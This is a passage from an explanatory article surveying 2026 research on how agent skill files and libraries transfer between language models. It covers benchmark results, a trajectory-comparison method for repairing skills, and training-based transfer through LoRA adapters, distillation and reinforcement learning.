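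| GPT-5-chat | 91.0% → 98.5% | 7.5 | 83% | 32.5% → 37.0% | 4.5 | 7% |
| GPT-4o (the author) | 96.3% → 99.3% | 3.0 | 81% | 23.9% → 29.1% | 5.2 | 7% |

On ALFWorld, the three models with the lowest starting scores gained by far the most points, but the stronger models had little left to gain. Qwen3.5-9B with the library did better than GPT-4o without it. The library removed roughly four fifths of the failures for five of the six models, strong or weak, and nearly all of them for Qwen3.5-9B.

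The functions probably suit weak models because they leave the model less to do. The pattern is less clear on websites, which vary more than the rooms in ALFWorld. On WebArena, the smallest model gained the most, but GPT-4o gained the second most and GPT-4o-mini gained nothing. All six models needed fewer steps on both benchmarks.

In the OpenSkill experiments, skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 helped weaker models, but less than they helped Opus. Opus wrote the skills for SkillsBench tasks using web research and its own tests, and Yan and colleagues gave them unchanged to Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3 Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3. These four models scored 5.5 to 14.8 points higher than they did without skills, according to the researchers' project page. Opus gained 18.1 points, from 25.5% to 43.6%.

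The difference between Opus and the four weaker models doesn't precisely measure how much was lost in transferring the skills. Opus ran in the Claude Code harness and the others in Terminus 2, and the harness affects how much agents benefit from skills. The weaker models also had no skill libraries of their own for comparison.

A weak model has more room to improve, but it also has to be able to follow the skill. In the EvoMoSkill comparison, Qwen3.5-4B retained 59% of the possible benefit on ALFWorld with the library from Opus and 89% with the library from Qwen3-32B. Some general-purpose skills make weak models perform worse than they would with no skills.

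### Does it matter which model writes the skill?

*SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) compared skills written by GPT-5.4 with skills written by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model. Qwen3.5-9B used the skills in both cases. The four types of task were problems about airline rules, problems about NBA rules for signing and trading players, logic problems and ciphers.

When Qwen3.5-9B failed a practice problem, the author saw the failed attempt and the correct answer and wrote a short correction. Qwen3.5-9B then used it to try the problem again, and the system kept the correction only if that attempt succeeded. The author later merged corrections that also worked on each other's problems. One of the resulting skills covers teams that make several signings or trades in the same year. It tells the agent to process them in order and update the team's salary and remaining allowances after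 each one, and nothing in that procedure is specific to one model.

Without skills, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 49.0% across the four types of task. It averaged 75.3% with the skill library written by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 69.8% with the one written by GPT-5.4, so the stronger model did not produce the better library. Both libraries reached 60.0% on the NBA problems, so the whole difference came from the other three types. The ranking of the two libraries is uncertain because the test sets had only 45 to 100 problems each and He and Yang don't report how much the scores vary between runs.

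The experiment also didn't test transfer alone, because the user model, Qwen3.5-9B, had tried out the skills while the author was writing them, though the final libraries were frozen. A library written without those trials might have helped less. Qwen3.5-9B also didn't write a library itself, so the experiment can't show whether either author was better than it would have been.

In a small experiment, *SkillCraft* (2026) found larger differences depending on which model wrote the skills. Four models (Claude, Gemini, GLM and MiniMax) each wrote a set of skills while working on eight hard tasks, and all four then used each set. With Claude's skills, every model completed every task and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. With MiniMax's skills, token use ranged from 18% lower to 48% higher.

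The paper concludes that the quality of the model that writes the skills matters more than the ability of the model that uses them, but one of its results complicates this. Skills written by Gemini cut Claude's token use by 69.2% but Gemini's own by only 14.8%, so a capable model can get far more out of a skill library than the model that wrote it can.

A model can do worse with its own library than with none. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write control programs for simulated robots and save useful code and notes for later tasks. On RoboLab, a set of 105 cluttered scenes, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with another model's. They also found that a wrong belief saved in a library can spread to later tasks.

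This is consistent with the EvoMoSkill result, because a library's value depends on how good its contents are and how well they fit the model using them. In EvoMoSkill, one strong model wrote and carefully tested everything, so the libraries differed mainly in fit, and each model did best with its own. In SEAR, different models wrote the libraries, so the contents also differed in quality, and better contents evidently outweighed a worse fit.

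The same distinction helps explain a failure in the OpenSkill experiments. Yan and colleagues also transferred skills made with two rival methods, Memento and AutoSkill. Memento's skills helped the four weaker models, but with AutoSkill's they did worse than with no skills. Yan and colleagues suggest that AutoSkill's skills were too closely tied to the model that wrote them. But those skills hadn't helped Opus 4.6 either, which scored 24.7% with them, 25.5% with no skills and 30.1% with Memento's. The simpler explanation is that AutoSkill's skills weren't much use to any model.

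### How new were the test tasks?

A library could pass the frozen-library test because it contains a general procedure or because the test tasks are nearly the same as the earlier ones. The four main studies differ in how well they separate these possibilities:

| Study | Tasks used to make the skills | Test tasks | User models' own libraries tested? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feng, Tang and colleagues | 80 to 400 per benchmark, plus validation tasks | 134 to 1,400 other tasks from the same benchmark | Yes |
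| Guo and colleagues | 200 in ALFWorld, 406 in WebArena | 134 and 406 other tasks from the same benchmarks | No |
| He and Yang | 100 to 175 per type | 45 to 100 other tasks of the same type | No |
| Yan and colleagues | The test tasks themselves | The same tasks | No |

The OpenSkill result is the weakest evidence that skills carry general knowledge. Opus wrote a separate set of skills for each test task and tried them on that task, so the weaker models received advice from an agent that had already worked on the same task. Similarly, an agent that had prepared the October electricity report could give useful notes to another agent writing the same report, but this wouldn't show that the notes would help with the November report.

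The other three studies used new tasks of the same kind as the practice tasks. In ALFWorld, for example, both sets involve the same basic jobs, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere.

Feng, Tang and colleagues tested unfamiliar tasks by leaving one type of ALFWorld task out of a model's practice. On tasks that involve handling two objects, Qwen3-32B succeeded on 9 of 17, compared with 12 when its practice had included that type. Across three models and two omitted types, leaving a type out reduced the number of successes by at most three. Each model used its own library, though, so this test doesn't show whether a library works for a different model.

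*SkillBoost* (2026) reports that mathematics skills Claude Opus 4.6 had refined on one benchmark, LiveMath, also helped DeepSeek-V4-pro and Kimi-K2.6 on another, OlympiadBench. This test changed both the model and the benchmark, but the subject was still mathematics. None of these experiments gave a new model a library from a very different field.

### Copies, sizes and families

Researchers have tested transfer between identical copies of a model, between different models in one family, and between families.

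Two instances of one model have the same weights, so a skill that works for one should work for the other. Studies test this whenever a new instance uses a skill that an earlier one wrote, as GPT-4o did with its own library in the SKILL-DISCO experiments. Such a skill can still be bad, like the self-written skills that lowered scores in SkillsBench and on RoboLab.

A skill can also help in a different harness from the one it was developed in. In *SkillOpt* (2026), a spreadsheet skill developed in Codex raised the pass rate in Claude Code from 22.1% to 81.8%, slightly above the 80.4% reached with a skill developed in Claude Code itself. A mathematics skill moved from Codex to Claude Code added only 1.6 points.

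Within a model family, moving skills from larger to smaller models has mostly helped. In *SkillOpt*, skills developed on GPT-5.4 added 3.0 to 9.4 points for its smaller versions, mini and nano, on spreadsheet and mathematics tasks. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) moved libraries from Gemini 2.5 Flash to the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gained 10.7 to 32.8 points on five tasks. Moving skills from a smaller model to a larger one can also help. Qwen3-32B did better on all three EvoMoSkill benchmarks with the library from Qwen3.5-4B than with no skills.

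Skills refined on one company's model can also work for another's. *SkillBoost* compared skills refined on Claude Opus 4.6 with human-written ones, giving both to DeepSeek-V4-pro and Kimi-K2.6. The refined skills scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 14.3 points.

It is less clear whether skills transfer better within a model family than between families. In EvoMoSkill, the two Qwen models retained 82% of the possible benefit when they exchanged libraries, while transfers between Qwen and Claude Opus retained 66%. But Opus is much stronger than either Qwen model, so the gap in ability could be the cause. In SkillCommit, a Qwen model did better with skills from another Qwen model than with skills from GPT-5.4. In SKILL-DISCO, by contrast, the GPT-4o library helped both small Qwen models more than it helped GPT-4o-mini on both benchmarks.

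## Why do weaker models often fail with a stronger model's skill?

A skill that works for a strong model often leaves out steps that the strong model takes unprompted, and a weaker model may skip them. The skill can also prescribe a method that the weaker model can't carry out, so the model does worse than it would with no skill. Some failures come less from the model than from a missing program or a harness that handles skills differently. Weaker models can still benefit from a stronger model's skills. In the EvoMoSkill experiments, they gained from every frozen library, but GPT-5.6-Sol had developed and tested those libraries on tasks of the same kind.

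### Skills that lower a weaker model's score

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave the same public skills to strong and weaker models in the same harness. They used Anthropic's spreadsheet skill for 200 SpreadsheetBench tasks, a finance skill and a text-search skill for 70 OfficeQA questions about Treasury bulletins, and two statistics skills for 150 data-analysis questions from a benchmark called DABench. The strong models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B, scored higher with the skills in all five of their tests. The weaker models scored lower with the skills in six tests out of eight:

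| Benchmark | Weaker model | No skill | With the skill | Change in points | Strong model's change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-4.1 mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | +10.0 | +8.5 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | −8.5 | +8.5 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 15.5% | −6.5 | +4.5 |
| OfficeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 17.1% | 8.6% | −8.5 | +4.2 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 21.4% | 14.3% | −7.1 | +4.2 |
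| DABench | GPT-4.1 mini | 74.7% | 68.7% | −6.0 | +4.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 77.3% | 81.3% | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3% | 7.3% | −12.0 | +1.3 |

The two OfficeQA losses are only five or six questions each, so chance could explain either one alone. Chance is less likely to explain all six losses across three benchmarks and four models.

*Branch2Skill* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results for human-written skills. A skill for the ALFWorld household tasks raised GPT-5.5 from 83.6% to 91.8% but lowered GPT-5.4 mini from 73.1% to 56.7%. On OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, however, human-written skills raised GPT-5.4 mini by 23.8 and 6.8 points. Its scores fell on those same two benchmarks in Lan and colleagues' tests, so the outcome depends on the skill as well as on the model.

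### Steps that the skill leaves unsaid

Lan and colleagues propose that a strong model fills gaps in the skill without anyone noticing them. On spreadsheet tasks, for instance, GPT-5.4 tended to inspect the workbook before editing it and read back the changed cells afterwards, although the skill didn't explicitly include these steps.

GPT-4.1 mini often stopped sooner. In one task it had to rebuild a sheet, keep its formatting and enter totals as fixed numbers. It wrote the new workbook, ran the skill's recalculation script, got a report of zero errors and finished. The report also listed zero formulas, so the script had nothing to check. The agent never reopened the file to see whether the totals were right.

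The `meter-report` skill from the electricity example has a similar gap. Its second step is to run the check script and resolve every line the script lists. A strong model would probably find the cause of a suspicious reading, correct it and run the script again. A weaker model might delete the reading and carry on, which also clears the list.

### How a skill can do harm

Skipped steps explain why a weaker model gains little from a skill, but they don't fully explain why a skill would lower its score, because the model would presumably skip the same checks without the skill. For the score to fall, the skill has to replace something the model was already doing that worked.

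*SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for making slide presentations that recommends PptxGenJS, a JavaScript library. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 100 with the skill. Devstral Small, a much smaller model, mistook the library for a command-line program and repeatedly ran commands that didn't work. Without the skill, it used a Python library and scored 95.

A skill can also recommend a method that is too demanding for a weaker model. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines an exam-scheduling task that allows several methods. The task's skills favour integer programming, which searches for the best solution that satisfies a set of equations and limits. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time in all three attempts with them. In one of the attempts with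 the skills, it made an error in the equations, corrected it, and spent the remaining time debugging the search. GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts with the same skills in the same harness. In one attempt its search program also got cut off, but GPT-5.5 stopped following the skill's advice and switched to a simpler method that the task allowed.

Following half of a procedure can be worse than ignoring it. *Skill-Use* compared 779 attempts in which an agent opened the relevant skill with attempts by the same model on the same task without skills. On average, the skill helped only when the agent scored above about 0.5 out of 1 for using it. The paper attributes this to agents committing to the skill's tools or format but failing to carry the method through, so they get neither the skill's result nor their own usual one. But failure may also partly cause the low scores, since an attempt that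 goes wrong early leaves many of the skill's later steps undone.

### Comparing two agents step by step

Lan and colleagues' repair method compares the trajectories of a strong and a weaker agent on the same task to find unstated steps. Raw trajectories are hard to compare because agents write different code and explanations for the same step, so a language model first reduces each trajectory to a list of steps. Each step has one of six roles (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other), a short label such as "run the check script", and details copied from the trajectory. The model processes both trajectories together so that equivalent steps get the same label.

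The graph edit distance measures how far apart the two lists are. It is the lowest total cost of matching the steps of one list to those of the other while keeping both in order, with these costs:

| Pair of steps | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Same role, same label | 0 |
| Same role, different label | 0.5 |
| Different role, same label | 0.75 |
| Different role, different label | 1 |
| A step with no partner | 1 |

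Suppose that both agents prepare the October electricity report and the check script lists Leeds. The cheapest alignment of their steps is:

| Strong agent | Weaker agent | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setup: open the skill | Setup: open the skill | 0 |
| Validate: run the check script | Validate: run the check script | 0 |
| Recover: correct the unit | Recover: delete the reading | 0.5 |
| Validate: run the check script | No partner | 1 |
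| Output: fill in the report | Output: fill in the report | 0 |
| Total | | 1.5 |

No alignment has a lower total penalty. The strong agent has one more step, so at least one step must be left unpaired, which adds 1. The weaker agent's deletion has no exact match, which adds at least 0.5. Pairing the steps by position would give a total of 2.5, because the strong agent's second check would be paired with the weaker agent's report, and the strong agent's report would be left unpaired.

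To compare tasks of different lengths, Lan and colleagues divide the distance by the combined number of steps:

```
normalized distance = distance / (m + n) = 1.5 / (5 + 4) ≈ 0.17
```

Here *m* and *n* are the lengths of the two lists. The result is 0 for identical lists and 1 if no way of matching steps gives a lower total penalty than leaving them all unmatched.

### Turning the differences into edits

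A single number doesn't show where the weaker agent went wrong. Another model, the diagnoser, therefore sorts the differences into five types, each with its usual edits:

| Type of gap | What the weaker agent did | Usual edit to the skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing step | Performed a role less often than the strong agent | Add a required step and a test for when it is complete |
| Weak step | Performed the step to a lower standard | Clarify the instruction, add a required check, or forbid the bad practice |
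| Wrong extra step | Took a step that failed and that the strong agent never took | Forbid the step |
| Different order | Took the same steps in another order | Reorder the instructions |
| Wrong skill | Left a skill unopened that the strong agent used | Extend that skill's description |

In the electricity example, the second run of the script is a missing step, and the deletion is a weak step.

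The full repair loop works as follows:

1. The strong agent attempts 20 training tasks with the original skill, up to five times each. Any task that it never solves drops out.
2. The weaker agent attempts the remaining tasks with the current version of the skill.
3. The diagnoser compares the trajectories and groups gaps that recur across tasks. It proposes an edit if a gap appears in at least one failed task or at least two successful ones.
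4. A further model, the patcher, makes all the edits in one pass.
5. The loop returns to step 2, for up to six rounds. Lan and colleagues then keep the version with the highest pass rate on 30 validation tasks.

From the second round on, the diagnoser also checks whether its earlier edits worked. If a gap still causes as many failures as before, the next edit must replace the old instruction with a different kind. If the gap causes more failures, the diagnoser first reverses or narrows the earlier edit.

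The spreadsheet skill for GPT-4.1 mini needed a second round of edits. The first round got the agent to recalculate its workbooks, but it still accepted superficial signs of success. In one task it only confirmed that the output file existed, and in another it read back row 4 when the results belonged in row 3. Seven tasks failed this way, more than in the round before. The next edit required the agent to reopen the saved workbook twice, once to check the formulas and once to check the values. It had to check the cells named in the request, the first and last edited rows, one row in between, and one cell that should not have changed.

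Some edits removed rules instead of adding steps. The original spreadsheet skill required the model to always use Excel formulas and never enter values calculated in Python. The version for GPT-5.4 mini allows fixed values when the user asks for them. A strong model may have made that exception on its own, while a weaker one may have obeyed the rule even when it contradicted the user's request.

### How well the repair worked

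The table compares the repaired skills with those from EvoSkill, which also started from the original skills but saw only the weaker agent's failures and no strong agent's trajectories:

| Benchmark | Weaker model | EvoSkill | Repaired skill | Gain over the original skill | Gain over no skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-4.1 mini | 36.5% | 48.5% | 23.0 | 33.0 |
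| | GPT-5.4 mini | 50.0% | 51.5% | 12.0 | 3.5 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 17.0% | 26.0% | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| OfficeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 14.3% | 18.6% | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 27.1% | 30.0% | 15.7 | 8.6 |
| DABench | GPT-4.1 mini | 79.3% | 80.7% | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 86.0% | 86.0% | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| | Qwen3.5-2B | 13.3% | 22.0% | 14.7 | 2.7 |

The repaired skill did best in seven of the eight tests and tied with EvoSkill in the other. Much of its large gain over the original skill came from reversing the drop in scores that the original had caused. Compared with no skill, the repaired skill added 33 points in one test but only 1.5 to 8.7 in the other seven, and the 1.5-point gain amounts to one more correct answer on OfficeQA.

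The distances only partly support the theory of unsaid steps. In seven of the eight tests, the repaired skill brought the weaker agent's steps closer to the strong agent's than any alternative did. But the original skill had also brought them closer in four of the six tests where it lowered the score, so a weaker agent can evidently take much the same steps as a strong one and still get them wrong. For GPT-5.4 mini on spreadsheets, the original skill cut the normalized distance from 0.227 to 0.111 but lowered the pass rate by 8.5 points.

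The repaired spreadsheet skills also helped the strong model. GPT-5.4 passed 67.5% of the tasks with the original skill, 76.5% with the version repaired for GPT-4.1 mini and 81.3% with the version repaired for GPT-5.4 mini. One run of 200 tasks can't produce 81.3%, so that figure must come from several runs or a different number of tasks. Lan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 had been inconsistent in performing some of the steps that the original skill left out. Another possible reason is that the training tasks came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, so the repair may have added advice about that kind of task that would help any model.

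Lan and colleagues tested the skills on a new kind of task that still involves spreadsheets. They used 250 questions about tables from WikiTableQuestions, which the agent answers by writing into a spreadsheet cell. Replacing the original spreadsheet skill with the repaired one raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 44.4% to 69.2% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 75.6% to 77.6%. Lan and colleagues report no score without a skill, so part of the gain may again come from removing harmful instructions.

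Lan and colleagues give two limits of the method. It needs a strong agent that can solve the training tasks, since otherwise there is nothing to compare with. It also works mainly when the weaker agent skips steps, not when it lacks the ability to perform them. Their experiments include an example of missing ability. They left Qwen3.5 out of the OfficeQA tests because the documents often exceed its context window of 262,144 tokens, which clearer instructions wouldn't enlarge.

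### How much detail does a model need?

Making every step explicit can backfire. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, wrote the same ALFWorld skills at three levels of detail. The concise version of one skill is a single sentence about searching every surface and container once before going back to any. The moderate version adds when to apply the rule. The detailed version has six numbered steps, sample commands and a worked example. Success rates varied widely:

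| Model | No skill | Concise | Moderate | Detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 16.4% | 20.0% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 27.9% | 25.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 36.8% | 42.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 40.7% | 41.4% | 42.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.7% | 12.1% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 7.9% | 15.7% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.4% | 36.4% | 35.0% | 44.3% |

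The detailed skills were best for the three largest models and worst for the three smallest. Qwen3-8B did best with no skill. Its trajectories show that it often solved tasks on its own in a few direct actions, and that the skills led it to explore and deliberate more than necessary. Model size doesn't reliably predict the best level of detail, since Qwen3-4B did best with moderate skills and Gemma3-4B with concise ones.

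This seems to conflict with the repair method, which mostly makes skills more explicit. One difference is that Lan and colleagues added steps that a particular model had skipped, then tested the versions to choose among them. Yu and colleagues' detailed version spelled out everything for every model.

When Yu and colleagues adapted the skills to each model, even Qwen3-8B benefited. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeatedly rewrote the skills using the weaker model's failures and a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. Qwen3-8B's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 32.1% without skills to 57.9% with the adapted skills, and the other three Qwen3 models also got their best scores with them.

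The rewritten skills differed in content as well as length. In a simulated online shop, Qwen3-4B tended to guess at similar colours, so its skill required an exact match. Qwen3-8B gave up on products too easily, so its skill allowed it to buy the closest colour for partial credit. Each rule would probably have made the other model's problem worse. Adapting skills this way requires hundreds or thousands of trial runs per model and an automatic way to tell whether a run succeeded, which many real tasks lack.

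### Missing programs, permissions and different harnesses

A skill can also fail because the computer lacks software the skill needs. Chen and colleagues removed a required library in two tasks. Two Qwen models then succeeded in only 33% to 67% of attempts and produced two to four times as much text, mostly on workarounds that failed. Claude Opus 4.6 still succeeded every time, but it produced 56% to 69% more text because it had to diagnose the problem and install the library. Installing missing software is another step that a strong model can work out when the skill doesn't mention it.

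Sometimes the agent never sees the skill. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 research skills, some of which contain settings for a particular harness. If a check of those settings fails, the agent may not see the skill. A skill can also fail because the agent lacks the tools or permissions it needs. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou and colleagues explain that the harness, not the skill, determines which tools are available and what the agent may do with them. A step that ran in the skill author's test environment may therefore be blocked in a company's system. Neither work measures how often these problems occur.

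Even with everything installed, the harness can change the result. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the same scheduling skill in two harnesses. The model scored 100 in a minimal harness and 0 in OpenCode, which adds long tool descriptions to the prompt. In OpenCode, it made a formatting error that left its output unreadable to the test program. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the longer prompt.

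The harness also affects whether an agent opens a skill. In the *Skill-Use* tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the relevant skill in 32% of attempts in Claude Code and 65% in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.7 opened it in 97% of attempts in Claude Code and 84% in Codex. Once they had opened a skill in Claude Code, the two models followed it about equally well, meeting 59% and 61% of its weighted requirements. A model that seems unable to follow a skill may therefore not have opened it.

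Cheng and colleagues ran three models in each of three harnesses on the 87 SkillsBench tasks and explicitly told them to use the curated skills. The skills raised the average score of all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-27B, gained 4.6 points in Codex and 13.8 in OpenClaw, and it gained less than GPT-5.5 in every harness. On 32 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Each combination attempted each task only three times with the skills and three times without, so chance probably explains some of these differences.

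Many other studies run each model only in its own maker's harness, so they cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to run 11 models in each of four harnesses, but they have not yet published results.

### Why did purpose-built libraries transfer better?

Feng and colleagues had already made a repair similar to Lan and colleagues' in the EvoMoSkill libraries. They had a stronger model compare failed and successful attempts at the same tasks and add any action that the skill had omitted. The skills therefore included many of the steps that would otherwise have gone unstated before another model used them. This process may also explain why Qwen3.5-4B lost the most with the library developed on Claude Opus 4.6. Opus makes fewer mistakes, so its failures would have revealed fewer of the steps that a small model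 skips.

Those libraries also helped their original models more, raising their scores by 23.1 points on average. The public skills in Lan and colleagues' tests raised the strong models' scores by only 1.3 to 8.5 points. The gain of 1.3 points, for Qwen3.5-122B on DABench, is two questions out of 150. If a skill barely helps a strong model, even a little confusion can make a weaker model do worse with the skill than without it.

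Mistakes by several models may be more useful still. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills drawn from several models' attempts led to 73.1% accuracy across models, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from a single model's attempts. Skills from weaker models also transferred better than those from stronger ones, perhaps because the weaker models' attempts revealed more of what can go wrong.

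However, skills written by a strong model can work well for other models. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) reports that skills developed by Claude Opus 4.6 raised six other models' scores on SkillsBench by about 35 to 44 points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 29.6% to 65.0%, close to the 69.8% it reached with skills it had developed itself.

GPT-5.4 mini's results on ALFWorld suggest that how a skill is developed matters more than how weak the model is. The human-written skill had lowered its score by 16.4 points. Ren and colleagues then developed a skill for it. They had it try alternative actions at each step of 20 training tasks, and GPT-5.5 turned the comparisons into edits to the skill. With that skill, GPT-5.4 mini scored 87.3%, 14.2 points more than with no skill.

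## Can a skill be passed on by training instead of a file?

Training can pass a skill from one model to another, including habits that nobody has written down. It takes more time and computing power than copying a file, people can't read the result, and it sometimes passes on unintended traits. Most of the successes so far involve tasks that an agent can practise many times and a program can score.

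### What a file leaves out

A skill file contains only what its author could put into words. In the electricity example, the author can easily write that Leeds reports in megawatt-hours. A rule for when a reading looks odd enough to justify ten more tool calls is harder to write, because that depends on the size of the site, the season and many other cues. A model may judge such cases well without being able to state a rule for them. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SKILL0* that a model following a skill in its prompt is "executing skills, not learning them".

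In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions from its better attempts more likely. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B completed 17.6% of the ALFWorld household tasks with no skills, 23.8% with skills in its prompt, and 78.2% after reinforcement learning without skills. This suggests how much practice can add, but the gain doesn't reflect unspoken judgment alone, since training also teaches a small model to follow instructions and issue valid commands.

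### Copying weights or an adapter

The most direct way to pass on a trained skill is to copy the model's weights. Every computer that runs the copy then has the skill exactly as the original model learned it. But the copy replaces anything the receiving model had learned through its own training. It can also be large, at about 54 gigabytes for a model with 27 billion weights.

An adapter is a much smaller set of numbers that modifies a model's weights while leaving the originals intact. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix *W₀*:

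```
W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A
```

If *W₀* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*. The rank *r* sets the adapter's size, and *α* sets its strength. With *d* = *k* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, *W₀* has 16.8 million numbers and the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Because the adapter is a correction to one particular *W₀*, the receiver needs the same base model.

Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Skill-to-LoRA*, turned 21 SKILL.md files for software work into adapters for Qwen3.6-27B:

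1. A language model reads a SKILL.md file and writes requests that call for the skill.
2. The model answers those requests with the file in its prompt.
3. Training adjusts an adapter until Qwen gives similar answers without the file.
4. When a task needs the skill, the harness loads the 24-megabyte adapter and leaves the full text out of the prompt.

The agent passed 65 of 210 tasks with the adapters, 59 with no skills and 54 with the skills' full text. The six-task gain over no skills could be due to chance. Part of the benefit also seems unrelated to the particular skill. On a subset of the tasks, the agent passed 46.7% with the right adapter. It passed 35.6% with the adapter for the least similar skill, the same rate as with the text of the right skill.

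Zhang and Qi warn that an adapter learns a skill's main effect on behaviour but may lose rare cases and specific settings. An adapter for the electricity skill might learn to check totals but lose the fact about Leeds if few of its training examples involved Leeds.

Training a separate adapter for every skill is slow. *Parametric Skills* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, on about 101,000 skills. The hypernetwork converts a new skill file into an adapter in a single pass. On ALFWorld, switching from text to an adapter raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 75.9% to 93.4% and Qwen3.5-4B's from 24.5% to 90.2%. On SkillEval, a set of more realistic agent tasks, the gains for three models were only 0.04 to 6.4 points. The comparison also favours the adapters, because the hypernetwork had trained on examples of skill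 use and the models given the text had not. *LatentSkill* (2026) uses a similar method and lets the user adjust how strongly the adapter acts.

### Distillation on a teacher's trajectories

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The two can have different architectures if the outputs are text. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, used it to pass on the way a large agent works with tools:

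1. The teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, attempts 1,000 factual questions from HotpotQA and 2,000 mathematics problems. At each step it writes a thought and a short program, which can search Wikipedia or calculate, and then reads the program's output.
2. The researchers collect one trajectory per question and discard those with wrong answers.
3. They train students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights to reproduce the teacher's thoughts and programs.

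For one trajectory, training minimises

```
loss = − Σ_t log p_S(r_t, a_t | x, τ_<t)
```

Here *rₜ* and *aₜ* are the teacher's thought and action at step *t*, *x* is the question, and *τ* with subscript *<t* is everything before that step. The loss falls as the student assigns a higher probability *p_S* to what the teacher did. The loss leaves out the program outputs because the student will get those from its tools.

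Kang and colleagues also made two refinements. The teacher tended to rush into calculation when it worked as an agent, so they had it begin with the first step of an ordinary written solution. During testing, the student drafts eight actions at each step, discards any that fail to run, and chooses one whose output is the most common. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks:

| Student | As an agent, before training | Trained on written reasoning, no tools | Trained on agent trajectories | With both refinements |
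| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion weights | 1.8% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 7.9% | 21.3% | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| 3 billion | 21.2% | 27.7% | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| 7 billion | 36.5% | 33.5% | 39.9% | 42.7% |

The teacher scored 46.0% as an agent. Only two of the eight benchmarks used the kind of question the students had practised on, but the students also improved on others. On arithmetic with large numbers, for example, the 3-billion-parameter student rose from 25.8% to 64.2%.

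Much of what the smallest students learned was probably how to write programs that run, which most of them had struggled with before. The 7-billion-parameter model could already do this and gained only 3.3 points from the trajectories alone. Tool use didn't suit every problem. On the MATH benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 54.0% after training on trajectories and 61.8% after training on written reasoning.

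### Reinforcement learning with a skill library

A student trained on trajectories imitates the teacher, while reinforcement learning lets it practise and learn from its own results. *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the two methods with a library of written skills. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the teacher, OpenAI's o3, came from different companies.

1. The student attempts tasks. The teacher reads its successes and failures and writes 55 short skills, such as searching each place once before returning to any.
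2. The teacher writes demonstrations of how to apply the skills (7,500 for ALFWorld), and the student trains on them.
3. The student practises with relevant skills in its prompt, making eight attempts at each task. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
4. Every five training steps, the researchers test the student. For any type of task with a success rate below 40%, the teacher studies the failures and adds up to three skills. The library grows to 100 skills.

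In step 3, training compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

```
A_i = (R_i − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards
```

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage *A* of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and the actions in the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards don't show which actions were better.

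The student's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 14.8% to 89.9%, compared with 77.6% for the same reinforcement learning method without skills. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it rose from 7.8% to 72.7%, compared with 66.1% without skills. The 12.3-point advantage on ALFWorld seems to depend partly on the teacher's demonstrations, although Xia and colleagues attribute all of it to the skills. In their own tests, the student reached only 65.2% with the skill library but no demonstrations, which is worse than reinforcement learning without skills.

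The quality of the teacher also mattered. Qwen reached 42.5% on ALFWorld with skills it wrote itself. Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model, reached 88.5% with its own skills and 91.4% with skills written by o3, so a capable model can learn this way without a stronger teacher.

### Removing the skill text after training

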